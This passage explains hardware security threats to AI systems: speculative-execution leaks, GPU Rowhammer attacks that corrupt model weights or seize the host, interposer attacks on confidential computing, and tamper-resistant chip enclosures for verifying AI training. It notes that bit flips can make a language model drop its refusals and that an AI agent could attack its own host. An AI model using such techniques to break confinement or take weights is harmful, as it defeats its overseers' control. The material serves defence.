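Several teams of researchers announced this attack, called Spectre, in January 2018. They also announced Meltdown, in which a processor reads the kernel's memory before it finishes checking whether the program has permission. Meltdown potentially affected nearly every processor Intel had made since 1995, and the researchers used it to read up to about 500 kilobytes of protected memory a second.

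Operating system developers stopped Meltdown on existing machines by removing the kernel's memory from each program's address map, so the processor could no longer read that memory early. Spectre has no such general fix, because processors get much of their speed from prediction. Programmers instead add barriers to code that looks risky, and manufacturers try to keep predictions made for one program from affecting another.

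Researchers keep finding gaps in these barriers. In 2022 a group at ETH Zurich used an attack called Retbleed to get around a common Spectre defence, and found that closing the gap slowed processors by 14% to 39%. In May 2025 the group reported that Intel processors could record a program's prediction as the kernel's because they updated their records slightly too late. In September 2025 it described VMScape, an attack that could let a cloud customer read the memory of the program that runs the customer's virtual machine.

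These leaks differ greatly in speed. At the reported rates, copying a terabyte of weights would take this long:

| Attack | Reported rate per second | Time to copy a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Meltdown (2018) | About 500 kilobytes | 23 days |
| Intel prediction flaw (May 2025) | 5.6 kilobytes | Nearly 6 years |
| VMScape on one AMD processor (September 2025) | 32 bytes | About 1,000 years |

But 32 bytes is the length of a 256-bit encryption key. An attacker who had already copied the encrypted weights would need only the key, and even the slowest of these leaks could reveal it in about a second once the attacker had found where it was stored.

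Hardware can also leak secret keys from programs written so that their running time doesn't depend on the key. Apple's M-series processors contain a circuit that looks for numbers in memory that resemble addresses, and fetches whatever is stored at those addresses in case a program soon needs it. GoFetch, an attack published in 2024, used this circuit to recover keys from such programs, including one that ran Kyber, the encryption scheme that became ML-KEM. A proof that such a program always takes the same steps would still be correct, but its assumption that the same steps take the same time would be false.

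### How manufacturers repair a chip they have sold

Nobody can rewire a processor after sale, but manufacturers can change some of its behaviour with new microcode, the stored list of small steps the processor follows to carry out its more complicated instructions. New microcode, which the computer can load each time it starts, can alter an instruction or switch off a feature.

AMD fixed the Sinkclose processor flaw with updates that it expected would not reduce speed, though at first it planned no fix for some older models. Fixes slow a processor more when the flaw is in a feature that makes it fast. According to Intel, its 2023 microcode fix for a data-leaking flaw called Downfall could slow some programs by up to 50%.

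Updates can also go wrong. In January 2018 Intel told customers to stop installing an early Spectre fix because it was making some computers restart unexpectedly. Attackers can exploit the update mechanism too. AMD's processors accept new microcode only if it carries AMD's digital signature, but in 2025 Google researchers found that the signature check relied on an example key printed in a public NIST document. They forged an update that made the processor's random number instruction always return 4, which would have made any encryption key generated from those numbers easy to guess. An attacker would have needed control of the machine to install the update, and AMD has since corrected the check.

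### Rowhammer

Each cell of main memory stores one bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every cell many times a second. Reading a cell means opening its whole row, which drains a little charge from nearby rows. Normally the next refresh restores that charge long before any bit changes. But if a program opens the same row many thousands of times between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change its value. This is Rowhammer, a fault attack that researchers first described in 2014.

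Rowhammer can flip bits in nearby memory by repeatedly reading memory that the attacker is allowed to read, so permission checks don't stop it. The seL4 kernel is proven to keep one program from writing to another's memory, but the proof assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it.

Memory cells have become easier to flip as manufacturers have made them smaller. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the minimum number of row openings needed to flip a cell fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of memory, to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. The minimum for phone memory was 4,800.

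Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect frequently opened rows and refresh their neighbours early. Such a circuit can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also open many decoy rows. On the Nvidia RTX A6000, a professional graphics card, Lin and colleagues found that the circuit tracks 16 rows in each bank, a section of memory containing tens of thousands of rows. They could open rows in a bank about 393,000 times in total between refreshes, and flipping a bit took at least 12,300 openings of one row. An attacker who divides the openings equally among rows must therefore use more than 16 rows but fewer than about 393,000 / 12,300 = 32. This narrow range helps explain why the first attack on a graphics card flipped so few bits.

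### One flipped bit in a model's weights

AI models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks of an A6000 GPU, accessing each one repeatedly for about 30 hours, and flipped eight bits. That was enough to ruin the image-recognition models they tested, because of how computers store weights.

Many models store each weight in 16 binary digits, as

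w = ± 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + f / 1,024),

with five digits for the exponent e and ten for the fraction f. For weights smaller than 2, which most are, e is at most 15, so its leading digit is 0. If that digit flips to 1, e grows by 16 and the weight becomes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as large. A weight of 0.02 turns into about 1,311 and drowns out the weights around it.

The researchers tried four of their bit flips on five models. Two of the flips changed the leading digit of the exponent, and one of these cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, slightly worse than guessing at random among its 1,000 categories. The other two changed a digit in the fraction and shifted accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

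These are the worst results from 50 attempts for each flip and model, with the model in a different place in memory each time. Still, for the flip that did this damage to ResNet50, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The experiment also depended on the attacker sharing the card with the victim, the victim's software reusing freed memory predictably, and the card's error correction being off. The same method flipped no bits on an A100, a data-centre GPU, or on an RTX 3080 in a laptop.

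An owner would soon notice if bit flips had made a model useless. Subtler damage requires flipping specific bits. Zachary Coalson and colleagues reported in 2025 that flipping 25 or fewer well-chosen bits can make a language model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

### From the graphics card to the whole computer

Three attacks published in 2026 targeted the card's page tables instead of the model. A page table maps each address a program uses to a physical location, so it determines which memory the program can reach. If a bit flip in the attacker's own page table makes one of their addresses point to another part of the table, they can write new entries and reach everything on the card.

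In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this on an A6000. They copied secret keys from an encryption program and weights from a language model. They also changed one instruction in Nvidia's math library, which cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to 0% without altering their weights. An attacker with this kind of access could steal an AI company's model and corrupt its answers.

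A graphics card can also read and write parts of the main computer's memory. A hardware unit called the IOMMU controls which regions each device can reach, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. The attacks GDDRHammer and GeForge reached the computer's memory only with this unit off, which is the default in BIOS settings according to a news report quoted in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026). GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 and gained full control of the computer. GDDRHammer did not gain full control, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*.

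GPUBreach took over the computer even though the IOMMU was on. The attackers wrote only to memory that the card is allowed to use, where it leaves messages for Nvidia's driver. The driver didn't check a length given in these messages. This is the same mistake as in the example of the overlong customer name, but in a program with the kernel's privileges.

The attackers used a hardware fault to take control of the card, then used an ordinary software flaw in its driver to take control of the rest of the computer. Nvidia can fix the software flaw by adding the missing check. Trying to prove the driver correct would also have exposed the flaw, but only if the proof had to cover every message a hostile card could send.

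### Why error correction stopped the early attacks

Nvidia responded to GPUHammer by recommending error-correcting memory, or ECC, which stores extra check digits alongside the data (The Hacker News, 2025). In the usual type of code, any two valid patterns of digits differ in at least four places. One flip leaves a pattern that is still closest to the original, so the hardware can correct it. Two flips can leave the pattern halfway between valid ones, so the hardware detects an error but can't recover the original. Three flips can leave it one digit away from a *different* valid pattern. The hardware then "corrects" a fourth digit and passes on the wrong data without a warning.

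ECC therefore works as long as flips are rare enough to land in separate blocks. If n flips fall at random among m blocks, the number of blocks with two flips is about

n² / 2m.

An A6000 has 384 memory banks, each with about 8.4 million 16-byte blocks. At GPUHammer's rate of two flips per bank, an attacker would have to search about four million banks to find one double flip, meaning two flips in the same block. But ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double flips.

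Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to get far more flips. Their method opens the rows next to the target much more often than the decoys, and it takes advantage of the times when the card's protective circuit isn't watching. They tested four banks on each of four cards with ECC off. The last column gives the number of double flips that the formula predicts:

| Card | Flips with the GPUHammer method | Flips with GPUThor | Blocks with two flips | Predicted |
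|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 49 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 266 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 10 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 10 |

The formula comes close to the observed number of double flips on every card, so the number of single flips is enough to explain them. The A5000 also had two blocks with three flips each.

The advertised improvement of up to 23,500 times compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000, a less vulnerable card. When both are compared on the same card, the improvement ranges from 143 times on the A5000 to 2,602 times on the A6000, which is still enough to change what ECC can do.

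### What GPUThor did with error correction on

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack takes over the computer on all four cards with error correction (ECC) enabled, but the paper supports this only for the A6000. The researchers rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them switch ECC on, so that provider's customers couldn't follow Nvidia's advice to use it.

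With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors on the A6000 that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it silently miscorrected. They used the silent error in the GPUBreach attack on Nvidia's driver to take control of the computer, even with the IOMMU on.

The detected errors were also useful to the attackers, because the card keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds before it stops them. The attackers needed less than one millisecond to take over the computer, though this version of the attack worked only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in places the attackers could use.

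Preparation took about four days and the final attack took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole attack took just over a minute on the same card, so ECC still slows attackers down a lot. But the researchers had searched only about 1% of the card's memory, and searching more of it would probably reveal more usable errors.

Each detected error also stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The A6000 had about one such error an hour. If each reset takes 18 minutes, the average in one study of cloud machines, an attacker could keep the card out of service more than a fifth of the time. Nvidia's warranty policy treats a card as defective once a single bank has had nine such errors. The researchers reached that threshold within 18 hours, and they point out that dishonest owners could use the attack to claim free replacements.

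The researchers told Nvidia about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and the company published a security notice on 21 August. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, which summarises a press report, Nvidia now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and limiting untrusted programs. These measures are sensible, but none of them repairs the memory. Monitoring is also imperfect, because the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and the card counts silent miscorrections as ordinary corrections.

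### Software and hardware flaws compared

| | Software flaw | Chip design error (Sinkclose) | Speculative leak (Spectre, Meltdown) | Disturbance fault (Rowhammer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Mistake in code | Mistake in the chip's logic | Discarded work that changes later timing | Electrical effect between neighbouring rows |
| How people find it | Reading code, testing, failed proofs | Studying manuals and testing chips | Timing experiments | Hammering real memory |
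| Access needed | Often just a message | Control of the kernel | Usually a program on the same machine | Usually a program on the same machine or card |
| Can a patch remove it? | Yes | Usually, through microcode or firmware | Meltdown yes, Spectre only case by case | No, but settings can make attacks harder |
| Cost of the patch in speed | Usually negligible | None expected | From about 1% to 50% | 3% to 10% for AI programs with ECC on an A6000 |
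| Years in service | Days to decades | About 18 before disclosure | About 22 before disclosure, for Meltdown | Known since 2014 and still present |
| Machines that share it | All that run the code | Hundreds of millions | Most modern processors | Many, but each has different weak cells |

Fixing a hardware flaw can slow the chip, which gives owners a reason to leave the flaw open. Adding a length check to the receiving program costs the AI company almost nothing, but if a hardware fix slows 100,000 chips by 10%, the company needs about 11,000 more chips to do the same work. The cloud providers that offered A6000 cards with ECC off presumably made a similar calculation.

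Hardware flaws also last longer, because a complete repair often means buying a new chip. If the company replaces a fifth of its machines each year, two-fifths will still have the old chip three years after a corrected one goes on sale. In the depletion model, the flaw is gone only when the company retires its last old machine.

Some of the differences favour defenders. Copies of a program are identical, so an exploit developed on one usually works on the rest. But memory chips of the same model have weak cells in different places, so an attacker has to find them again on each card.

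### How much an attacker needs to know

Many security professionals think attacks like these are a minor danger. Enoch Root's article *GPUThor* (2026), written for the security company Kaspersky, calls them complex and largely theoretical. According to heise online, Google paid the GPUBreach researchers a $600 reward, while it sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser. Criminals usually have easier options, because these attacks require knowing the exact model of card, how its memory is arranged and which settings the owner has chosen, and already having a program running on it.

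The need for exact knowledge of the hardware is a weaker protection than it seems. Nvidia doesn't publish how its cards arrange their memory, but the cards are mass-produced, so anyone can buy or rent the same model and study it. The GPUHammer and GPUBreach teams also released their code. An attacker must still search for weak cells on the target itself, but Lin and colleagues found that, with ECC off, GPUThor cut this search on an A6000 from about 20 hours to 20 seconds. A highly capable AI should also be good at reverse engineering.

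The need to run a program on the target protects some systems much better than others. Customers who can only send text to the AI company's model have no obvious way to hammer its memory, so these attacks pose little threat to the narrow claim about the receiving program. A cloud provider is more exposed because it runs whatever programs strangers bring to the machines they rent. Researchers have also carried out Rowhammer attacks on ordinary computers using code in a web page, which the victim's browser runs automatically.

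An AI agent that attacks its own host may meet this condition from the start, since developers often let agents write and run programs. A company that relies on the operating system to confine such an agent also relies on the computer's memory.

For large AI companies, the sceptics' best argument is that the attacks have worked on only some cards. GPUThor flipped no bits on several others, including the RTX 4090, the L4, the L40 and the A30. The A30 and A100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as do the main chips in AI data centres, and none of these teams has flipped a bit in HBM on a GPU. But Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which HBM cells flipped after about 20,000 openings, so the memory isn't physically immune. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because a better method may succeed. On the A4000, the GPUHammer method flipped 23 bits, while GPUThor flipped 18,192.

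For now, most attackers will probably use a software flaw or a stolen password rather than attack the hardware. If companies prove their most exposed software correct, hardware attacks will deserve much more attention than a $600 reward suggests.

### What chip verification leaves out

Chip makers adopted formal verification earlier and more widely than most software companies. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions, because entries were missing from a table inside the chip. Replacing the processors cost Intel $475 million. Intel and AMD have since proved many of their arithmetic circuits correct. In 2009 Intel engineers reported that proofs had replaced much of the usual testing for the part of the Core i7 that carries out instructions.

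These proofs show that the circuit's logic produces the results its specification requires. A processor vulnerable to Spectre can pass such a check, because its specification describes the results of instructions, not how long they take. Researchers have begun to write specifications that also define what a processor may reveal through its timing. If manufacturers built processors to meet them, programmers could prove that their code leaks nothing beyond what the specification allows. A proof could in principle have caught Sinkclose, but somebody would have had to specify that no combination of settings exposes the protected code, and then prove it for the whole processor.

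Rowhammer lies outside a chip's logical description, which treats each memory cell as a digit that its neighbours cannot disturb. Engineers can still design a defence with a guarantee. Suppose that no cell flips until the rows beside it have been opened 12,000 times in total since its last refresh. If the memory counts every opening of every row and refreshes both neighbours whenever a row's count reaches 5,000, the two rows beside a cell can be opened at most 10,000 times in total before the cell is refreshed. No attacker, however clever, can then flip the cell with any pattern of reads.

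Standards for DDR5, a newer type of main memory, already describe such counters. *GPUBreach* argues that similar designs could eliminate the vulnerability in GPUs. The guarantee would depend on the measured figure of 12,000 and on the assumption that only adjacent rows matter. Researchers have already found exceptions to both. In the Half-Double attack, rows two places away helped to flip a cell. In the RowPress attack, keeping a row open longer greatly reduced the number of openings needed.

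## Attackers who can touch the machine

People who own, service or manufacture a server can read the signals between its chips, disturb its power supply and replace its parts. Memory that counts every row opening could block attacks that use any pattern of reads, but it can't stop a technician who removes a memory module and fits a recording device in the slot. If the AI company rents its servers, the owner of the data centre has more physical control over them than the company does.

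### What physical access adds

A processor exchanges data with main memory over the memory bus, a set of wires on the circuit board. Encryption can hide the data on these wires, but the addresses are often still readable. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker who records the addresses can learn a program's secrets from their pattern. If a hospital's program looks up a diagnosis in a table, for example, the address may reveal which row it read.

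Power use leaks information too. Some encryption programs raise a number to a secret exponent by working through the exponent's binary digits. They square for every digit, and also multiply if the digit is 1. If the two operations draw different currents, an attacker can work out the digits from a recording of the current. For example, the sequence square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply means 1011. Changing currents also emit faint radio signals, so a small antenna may pick up the same pattern.

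Programmers can make the code do the same operations for both digits, but smaller differences remain. Averaging n measurements reduces random noise by a factor of √n. An attacker who records the same computation a million times can therefore detect a difference about a thousandth the size of the noise.

Physical access also lets an attacker cause errors at a chosen moment, which is difficult with faults triggered from software. A very short drop in voltage slows the signals in a chip, so it stores a wrong result. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how attackers use this against secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only software signed by its manufacturer. The attacker replaces the software and drops the voltage just as the chip checks the signature. If the chip has no protection against such drops, the replacement software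 can pass the check. A proof that the checking code is correct doesn't help, because the chip doesn't run the code as written.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is a way to protect the AI company's weights while the model runs, when ordinary encryption no longer hides them. The processor encrypts whatever a protected program writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip.

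Suppose the company wants to run its model on a cloud provider's server without letting the provider see the weights. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, describes a procedure that would work like this:

1. The provider loads the company's program. The processor computes a hash of it, a short number that would change if anyone altered the program.
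2. The processor writes a report with the hash, its own model and firmware version, and a temporary encryption key for talking to the program. It signs the report with a key protected by the hardware, which the manufacturer has certified.
3. The company checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer and that the hash is the right one.
4. The company sends the program the key to the encrypted weights, using the temporary key so that nobody else can read it.
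5. The program decrypts the weights inside the processor, which encrypts them again whenever they go out to memory.

The signed report is an attestation, which identifies the software a chip is running. It lets the company shrink its trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The company no longer has to trust the provider's operating system or administrators, but it still has to trust the processor, its manufacturer and all the code in the protected program.

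That code often includes start-up software from the provider. According to ANSSI, no current cloud service for protecting whole virtual machines lets a customer check every step from start-up to the running program. Confidential computing also does not protect availability, because the provider can switch the server off.

The manufacturers' guarantees cover software attacks by other customers and the provider's administrators. They don't cover attacks by people with physical access, or by anyone who gets copies of the secret keys from the manufacturer. ANSSI advises customers not to rely on confidential computing if they think the provider may be hostile. Those customers should instead choose a provider they trust or use their own guarded hardware.

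### How a cheap device defeated memory encryption

Three attacks published in 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. They worked without breaking the cipher because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always looks the same after encryption. An attacker can't read an encrypted value but can recognise it when it appears again.

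That is enough to steal a signing key. A common way of signing uses a private key d and a new secret number k for each signature. If z is a number computed from the signed text, the signature consists of a number r and

s = (z + r · d) / k.

(Real signatures use remainders after division by a large prime.) Anyone who learns k can work out the private key:

d = (s · k − z) / r.

With small numbers, if z = 10, r = 4, s = 7 and k = 6, then d = (7 × 6 − 10) / 4 = 8.

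The signing program handles k a few bits at a time and looks up each group in a table. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k needs 64 lookups. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, recorded the encrypted form of each entry, then recognised the entries as the program used them. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. Code whose running time doesn't depend on the key gives no protection against this attack, because it doesn't rely on timing.

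Their device could monitor only one of the 16 memory channels on an Intel server, so they modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel and made the processor keep fetching it from memory. The attacker must therefore control the server's operating system as well as its circuit board, which is easy for an owner but harder for a visitor. Once the device is in place, the attack takes three minutes, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

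Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that changes memory traffic instead of recording it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device behaves normally during the server's start-up checks. When the attacker later flips a switch, it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. This also lets the attacker put back old encrypted data without being able to read it. For example, if the AI company removed a dismissed employee from a list of authorised users, the attacker could restore the old list.

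| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Method | Redirects addresses | Records encrypted data | Records encrypted data |
| Intel | Attacker can read and change memory protected by SGX | Attacker gets the attestation key for SGX | Attacker gets a key that can vouch for both SGX and TDX |
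| AMD | Attacker breaks the protection of SEV-SNP | None reported | Attacker gets a signing key from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP |
| Nvidia | None reported | None reported | Attacker passes a GPU check while running programs unprotected |

SGX protects part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. AMD had recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from a hostile operating system, but the encrypted data still crosses the memory bus, where the interposer can record it.

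In the Nvidia attack, Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A customer who checked both reports would have believed that a model was running under protection when it wasn't. The researchers didn't extract a key from a graphics card, so the result is narrower than it may sound.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An intruder still has to get into the data centre, whereas the equipment was the main expense for someone who already owns or services the server.

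A stolen attestation key can also be used away from the machine it came from. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and then sign false reports for any computer, letting it "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). If the AI company accepts any processor with a valid Intel signature, it may send the attacker the decryption key for its weights.

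Sharing one secret among many machines makes this worse. A blockchain network for private contracts, called Secret, kept a single master key on every computer that validated transactions. Chuang and colleagues attacked one such computer and obtained the key for the whole network. An AI company that runs copies of a model on 1,000 servers has a similar problem, because a thief needs to steal the weights from only one.

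### Why the manufacturers call these attacks out of scope

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel pointed to its 2021 statement that this form of memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against changed or replayed data. Intel therefore didn't plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fixes for TEE.fail, because AMD excludes physical attacks from the guarantees of SEV-SNP. AMD gave the same answer to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

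Schneier on Security objects that such protection is supposed to withstand physical access. The manufacturers assume that an honest operator guards the server, but many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. ANSSI points out that sellers often present it as being as secure as a machine on the customer's own premises. The manufacturers published their exclusions, so they didn't break a promise, but their guarantee is of little use to customers who want protection from a dishonest operator.

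Intel's older version of SGX, for personal computers, had stronger encryption, which encrypted the same data differently each time and detected when an attacker replaced data with an older copy. Detecting old copies requires a record of the latest version of every block of memory, and further records to protect those records. If each record covers eight below it, 512 megabytes of memory in 64-byte blocks needs eight levels of records, and a terabyte needs twelve. Intel's server version dropped these protections as it raised the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The 2025 attacks are therefore evidence about a trade-off between speed, capacity and security, and don't show that memory encryption has to fail.

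The trade-off is hard to reverse on chips already sold. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption circuit in its current processors. Some recent Xeon processors have an integrity mode that Intel recommends as extra protection against redirected addresses. The mode should help against Battering RAM, but it wouldn't by itself stop TEE.fail, because it detects changed data and doesn't prevent an attacker from recognising repeated data.

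Since then, some services have started to check where a processor is. A cloud provider can confirm that a particular chip is in one of its guarded buildings, and a customer can refuse to send secrets to any other chip. This stops an attacker from using a key extracted at home, but it puts the provider's guards and technicians back in the trusted computing base. KU Leuven says that data-centre maintenance staff could install its device and that the attack leaves no trace.

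Manufacturers sometimes fix physical attacks that their threat models exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists firmware updates against one such attack, which could let someone with physical access run their own code on the processor's security chip. The updates, which AMD released between November 2025 and April 2026, were enough to fix the problem.

Some attacks on SEV-SNP don't require modifying the hardware. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud provider alters the server's startup firmware so that it no longer locks the settings that route memory traffic. The provider can then read a customer's protected memory and forge attestations. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted, so Fabricked breaks a guarantee that AMD did give.

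### The case for provably secure hardware

Other researchers think physical security can be engineered to a much higher standard. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want to build their proof requirements into "provably compliant hardware", which physically can't act against its specification. They argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof can be violated somehow, and a sufficiently intelligent attacker may find out how.

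That is true of a mathematical description of a computer, but Rowhammer shows that a real machine can behave differently. Tegmark and Omohundro list this gap as an unsolved problem. They want researchers to bound the error in any formal model of hardware, and ideally to prove that a device would detect "*every* physically possible attack".

A small proof of this kind is easy. To detect tampering, a designer can surround a chip with a mesh of fine wires and erase its keys if a wire breaks. Suppose the wires are straight and parallel, each 0.1 mm wide, with gaps of 0.2 mm. Any stretch longer than 0.4 mm across the wires contains the full width of at least one of them, so a round hole wider than 0.4 mm must cut a wire, however skilled the attacker is. But a hole narrower than 0.2 mm can pass between the wires, and a careful attacker might connect a bypass around a wire before cutting it. The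 designer needs other sensors for attacks the proof doesn't cover.

*Provably Safe Systems* gives SGX as an example of secure hardware already on sale. Two years later a $50 device defeated it. Tegmark and Omohundro didn't claim that SGX was provably secure, but its failure shows how far products on the market are from that standard.

### The flexHEG design

flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposal for AI chips that can prove how people have used them. Two governments might agree to limit the training of powerful models, for example, and each would want evidence that the other was complying. The owner of the chip is then one of the attackers. In the design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip and a second processor that monitors its work and signs reports about it. If anyone tampers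 with the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip for good.

Davidad describes the enclosure's defences in the same talk in which he claims that the defender "just wins" in software. Sensors on the enclosure's surface detect heat, electrical interference and mechanical intrusion. Noise generators mask any radio waves and ultrasound that escape. The keys that decrypt the memory are never stored in readable form. The chip regenerates them from tiny random variations in its structure, and cutting into that structure should destroy them.

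He argues that such an enclosure is feasible because every volume has a surface and signals weaken with the square of the distance. It should be possible to list every way information can get out and block each one with noise. Still, he calls securing hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks "less clearly possible" than securing software, and says his design breaks the problem into six smaller ones that engineers haven't completely solved.

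The surface argument has merit because physics offers only a few ways to carry a signal out of a box: electromagnetic fields, sound and other movement, heat, and streams of matter or particles. Defenders can list all of these much more easily than they can list every software attack, since attackers can always invent new ones.

The list doesn't settle how strong a signal each carrier can bring out. Distance offers little protection from an attacker who can hold an antenna against the enclosure, and a signal that travels along the power cable doesn't fade with the square of the distance. The enclosure must also have openings. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that AI chips draw hundreds of watts, which the enclosure must release as heat without weakening its boundary.

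Noise slows a leak but doesn't completely stop it. If a channel has bandwidth B, and the signal has S/N times the power of random noise, the most information that can get through each second is

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N).

Suppose the signal has a millionth of the power of the noise, over a bandwidth of one million cycles a second. The channel can then carry at most about 1.4 bits a second. Stealing a terabyte of weights this way would take about 176,000 years, but a 256-bit key could leak in three minutes. If the company replaced the key every minute, at most 87 bits of each key could leak, and the attacker would have to guess the other 169. So masking noise can give a useful guarantee when designers combine it with frequent key changes. The guarantee assumes that they know the signal-to-noise ratio, which an attacker with several antennas might raise by separating the signal from noise that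 comes from a different spot.

### Sensors and false alarms

The enclosure also depends on its sensors, so attackers will try to defeat them first. They might act slowly enough that no reading looks abnormal, or cut the power. A battery keeps the sensors running only until it runs out. O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure that needs no battery while it is switched off, because the chip regenerates its key from random variations in the enclosure. If someone damages the enclosure while it is off, the chip can't regenerate the right key.

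More sensitive tamper sensors produce more false alarms. If each of a data centre's 100,000 chips has one false alarm a century, the data centre has about 1,000 a year. When an alarm only erases a chip's keys, the company can restore them if it has copies elsewhere. But if every alarm permanently disables a chip, the company loses about 1% of its chips each year. Its engineers would then want to make the sensors less sensitive, which would help attackers.

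Even perfect sensors wouldn't keep the service running. Davidad accepts that an attacker can always crush a machine or cut it open, and wants it to "fail bricked", becoming useless without giving up any data. This protects confidentiality but sacrifices availability, so a saboteur still succeeds. Tegmark and Omohundro make the same point about self-destructing hardware. The flexHEG designers keep the tamper response separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger it over a network, but anyone in the room could still set it off.

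O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it. By that definition, a chip that is tamper-proof today could stop being so when more capable attackers arrive. They also say that some tools for attacking chips, such as electron microscopes and ion beams that can add or remove material, are getting cheaper.

If inspectors visit regularly, an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering may be enough to deter a government from cheating on many chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with such an enclosure built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development, counted from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding enclosures to existing chips would be faster but would give attackers more chances to separate the parts.

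### Chips altered before delivery

A tamper-proof enclosure does not help if the chip inside it was sabotaged before it was installed. A hardware Trojan is a change that someone makes to a chip's circuit during design or manufacture, usually so that the chip does something harmful when it receives a secret trigger. The trigger might be one particular 64-digit binary number. A buyer who tried a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. A proof about the chip's design would not cover a change that the factory made afterwards.

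The buyer could look at the circuit instead. A thorough inspection requires removing the chip's layers one at a time, which destroys it, so the buyer can inspect a sample but never the chips that go into use. If 1% of the chips are altered, inspecting 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an attacker has altered a single chip in a shipment of 100,000, the same inspection has a 0.3% chance of finding it.

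A Trojan can also be very hard to see. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues designed one that changes the chemical treatment of a few existing transistors in a random number generator, without adding any wires or transistors. The generator's keys then look random but have only about four billion possible values. The altered design passed its built-in test. A year later other researchers showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, but somebody would have to examine the right transistors among billions. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder both for an attacker to find the right place to alter and for a defender to find the alteration.

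Few attackers could plant a Trojan in a factory, and a manufacturer caught doing it would lose its customers. Tampering during delivery is easier. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, added surveillance devices and sent the packages on.

Buying chips from two manufacturers reduces only some of the risks. If chips from both do every calculation and the system stops when their answers differ, one malicious chip can't corrupt a result unnoticed. But both chips need the weights, so either could leak them, and thieves would have two factories to infiltrate. The company's costs would also double. Manufacturers also hold keys that certify attestations, and anyone who copies those keys can make a false report look genuine without altering a chip.

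### Air gaps and one-way links

Owners can also protect a machine by air-gapping it, which means giving it no network connection. This stops every attack that needs one, however intelligent the attacker is, but people still have to bring in software and data. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on USB sticks.

A data diode is a link that physically carries data in only one direction. An optical fibre connects a light source at one end to only a light detector at the other, so no software flaw can make the detector send light back. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send each message more than once. If one message in 1,000 is lost at random, sending three copies reduces the losses to one in a billion.

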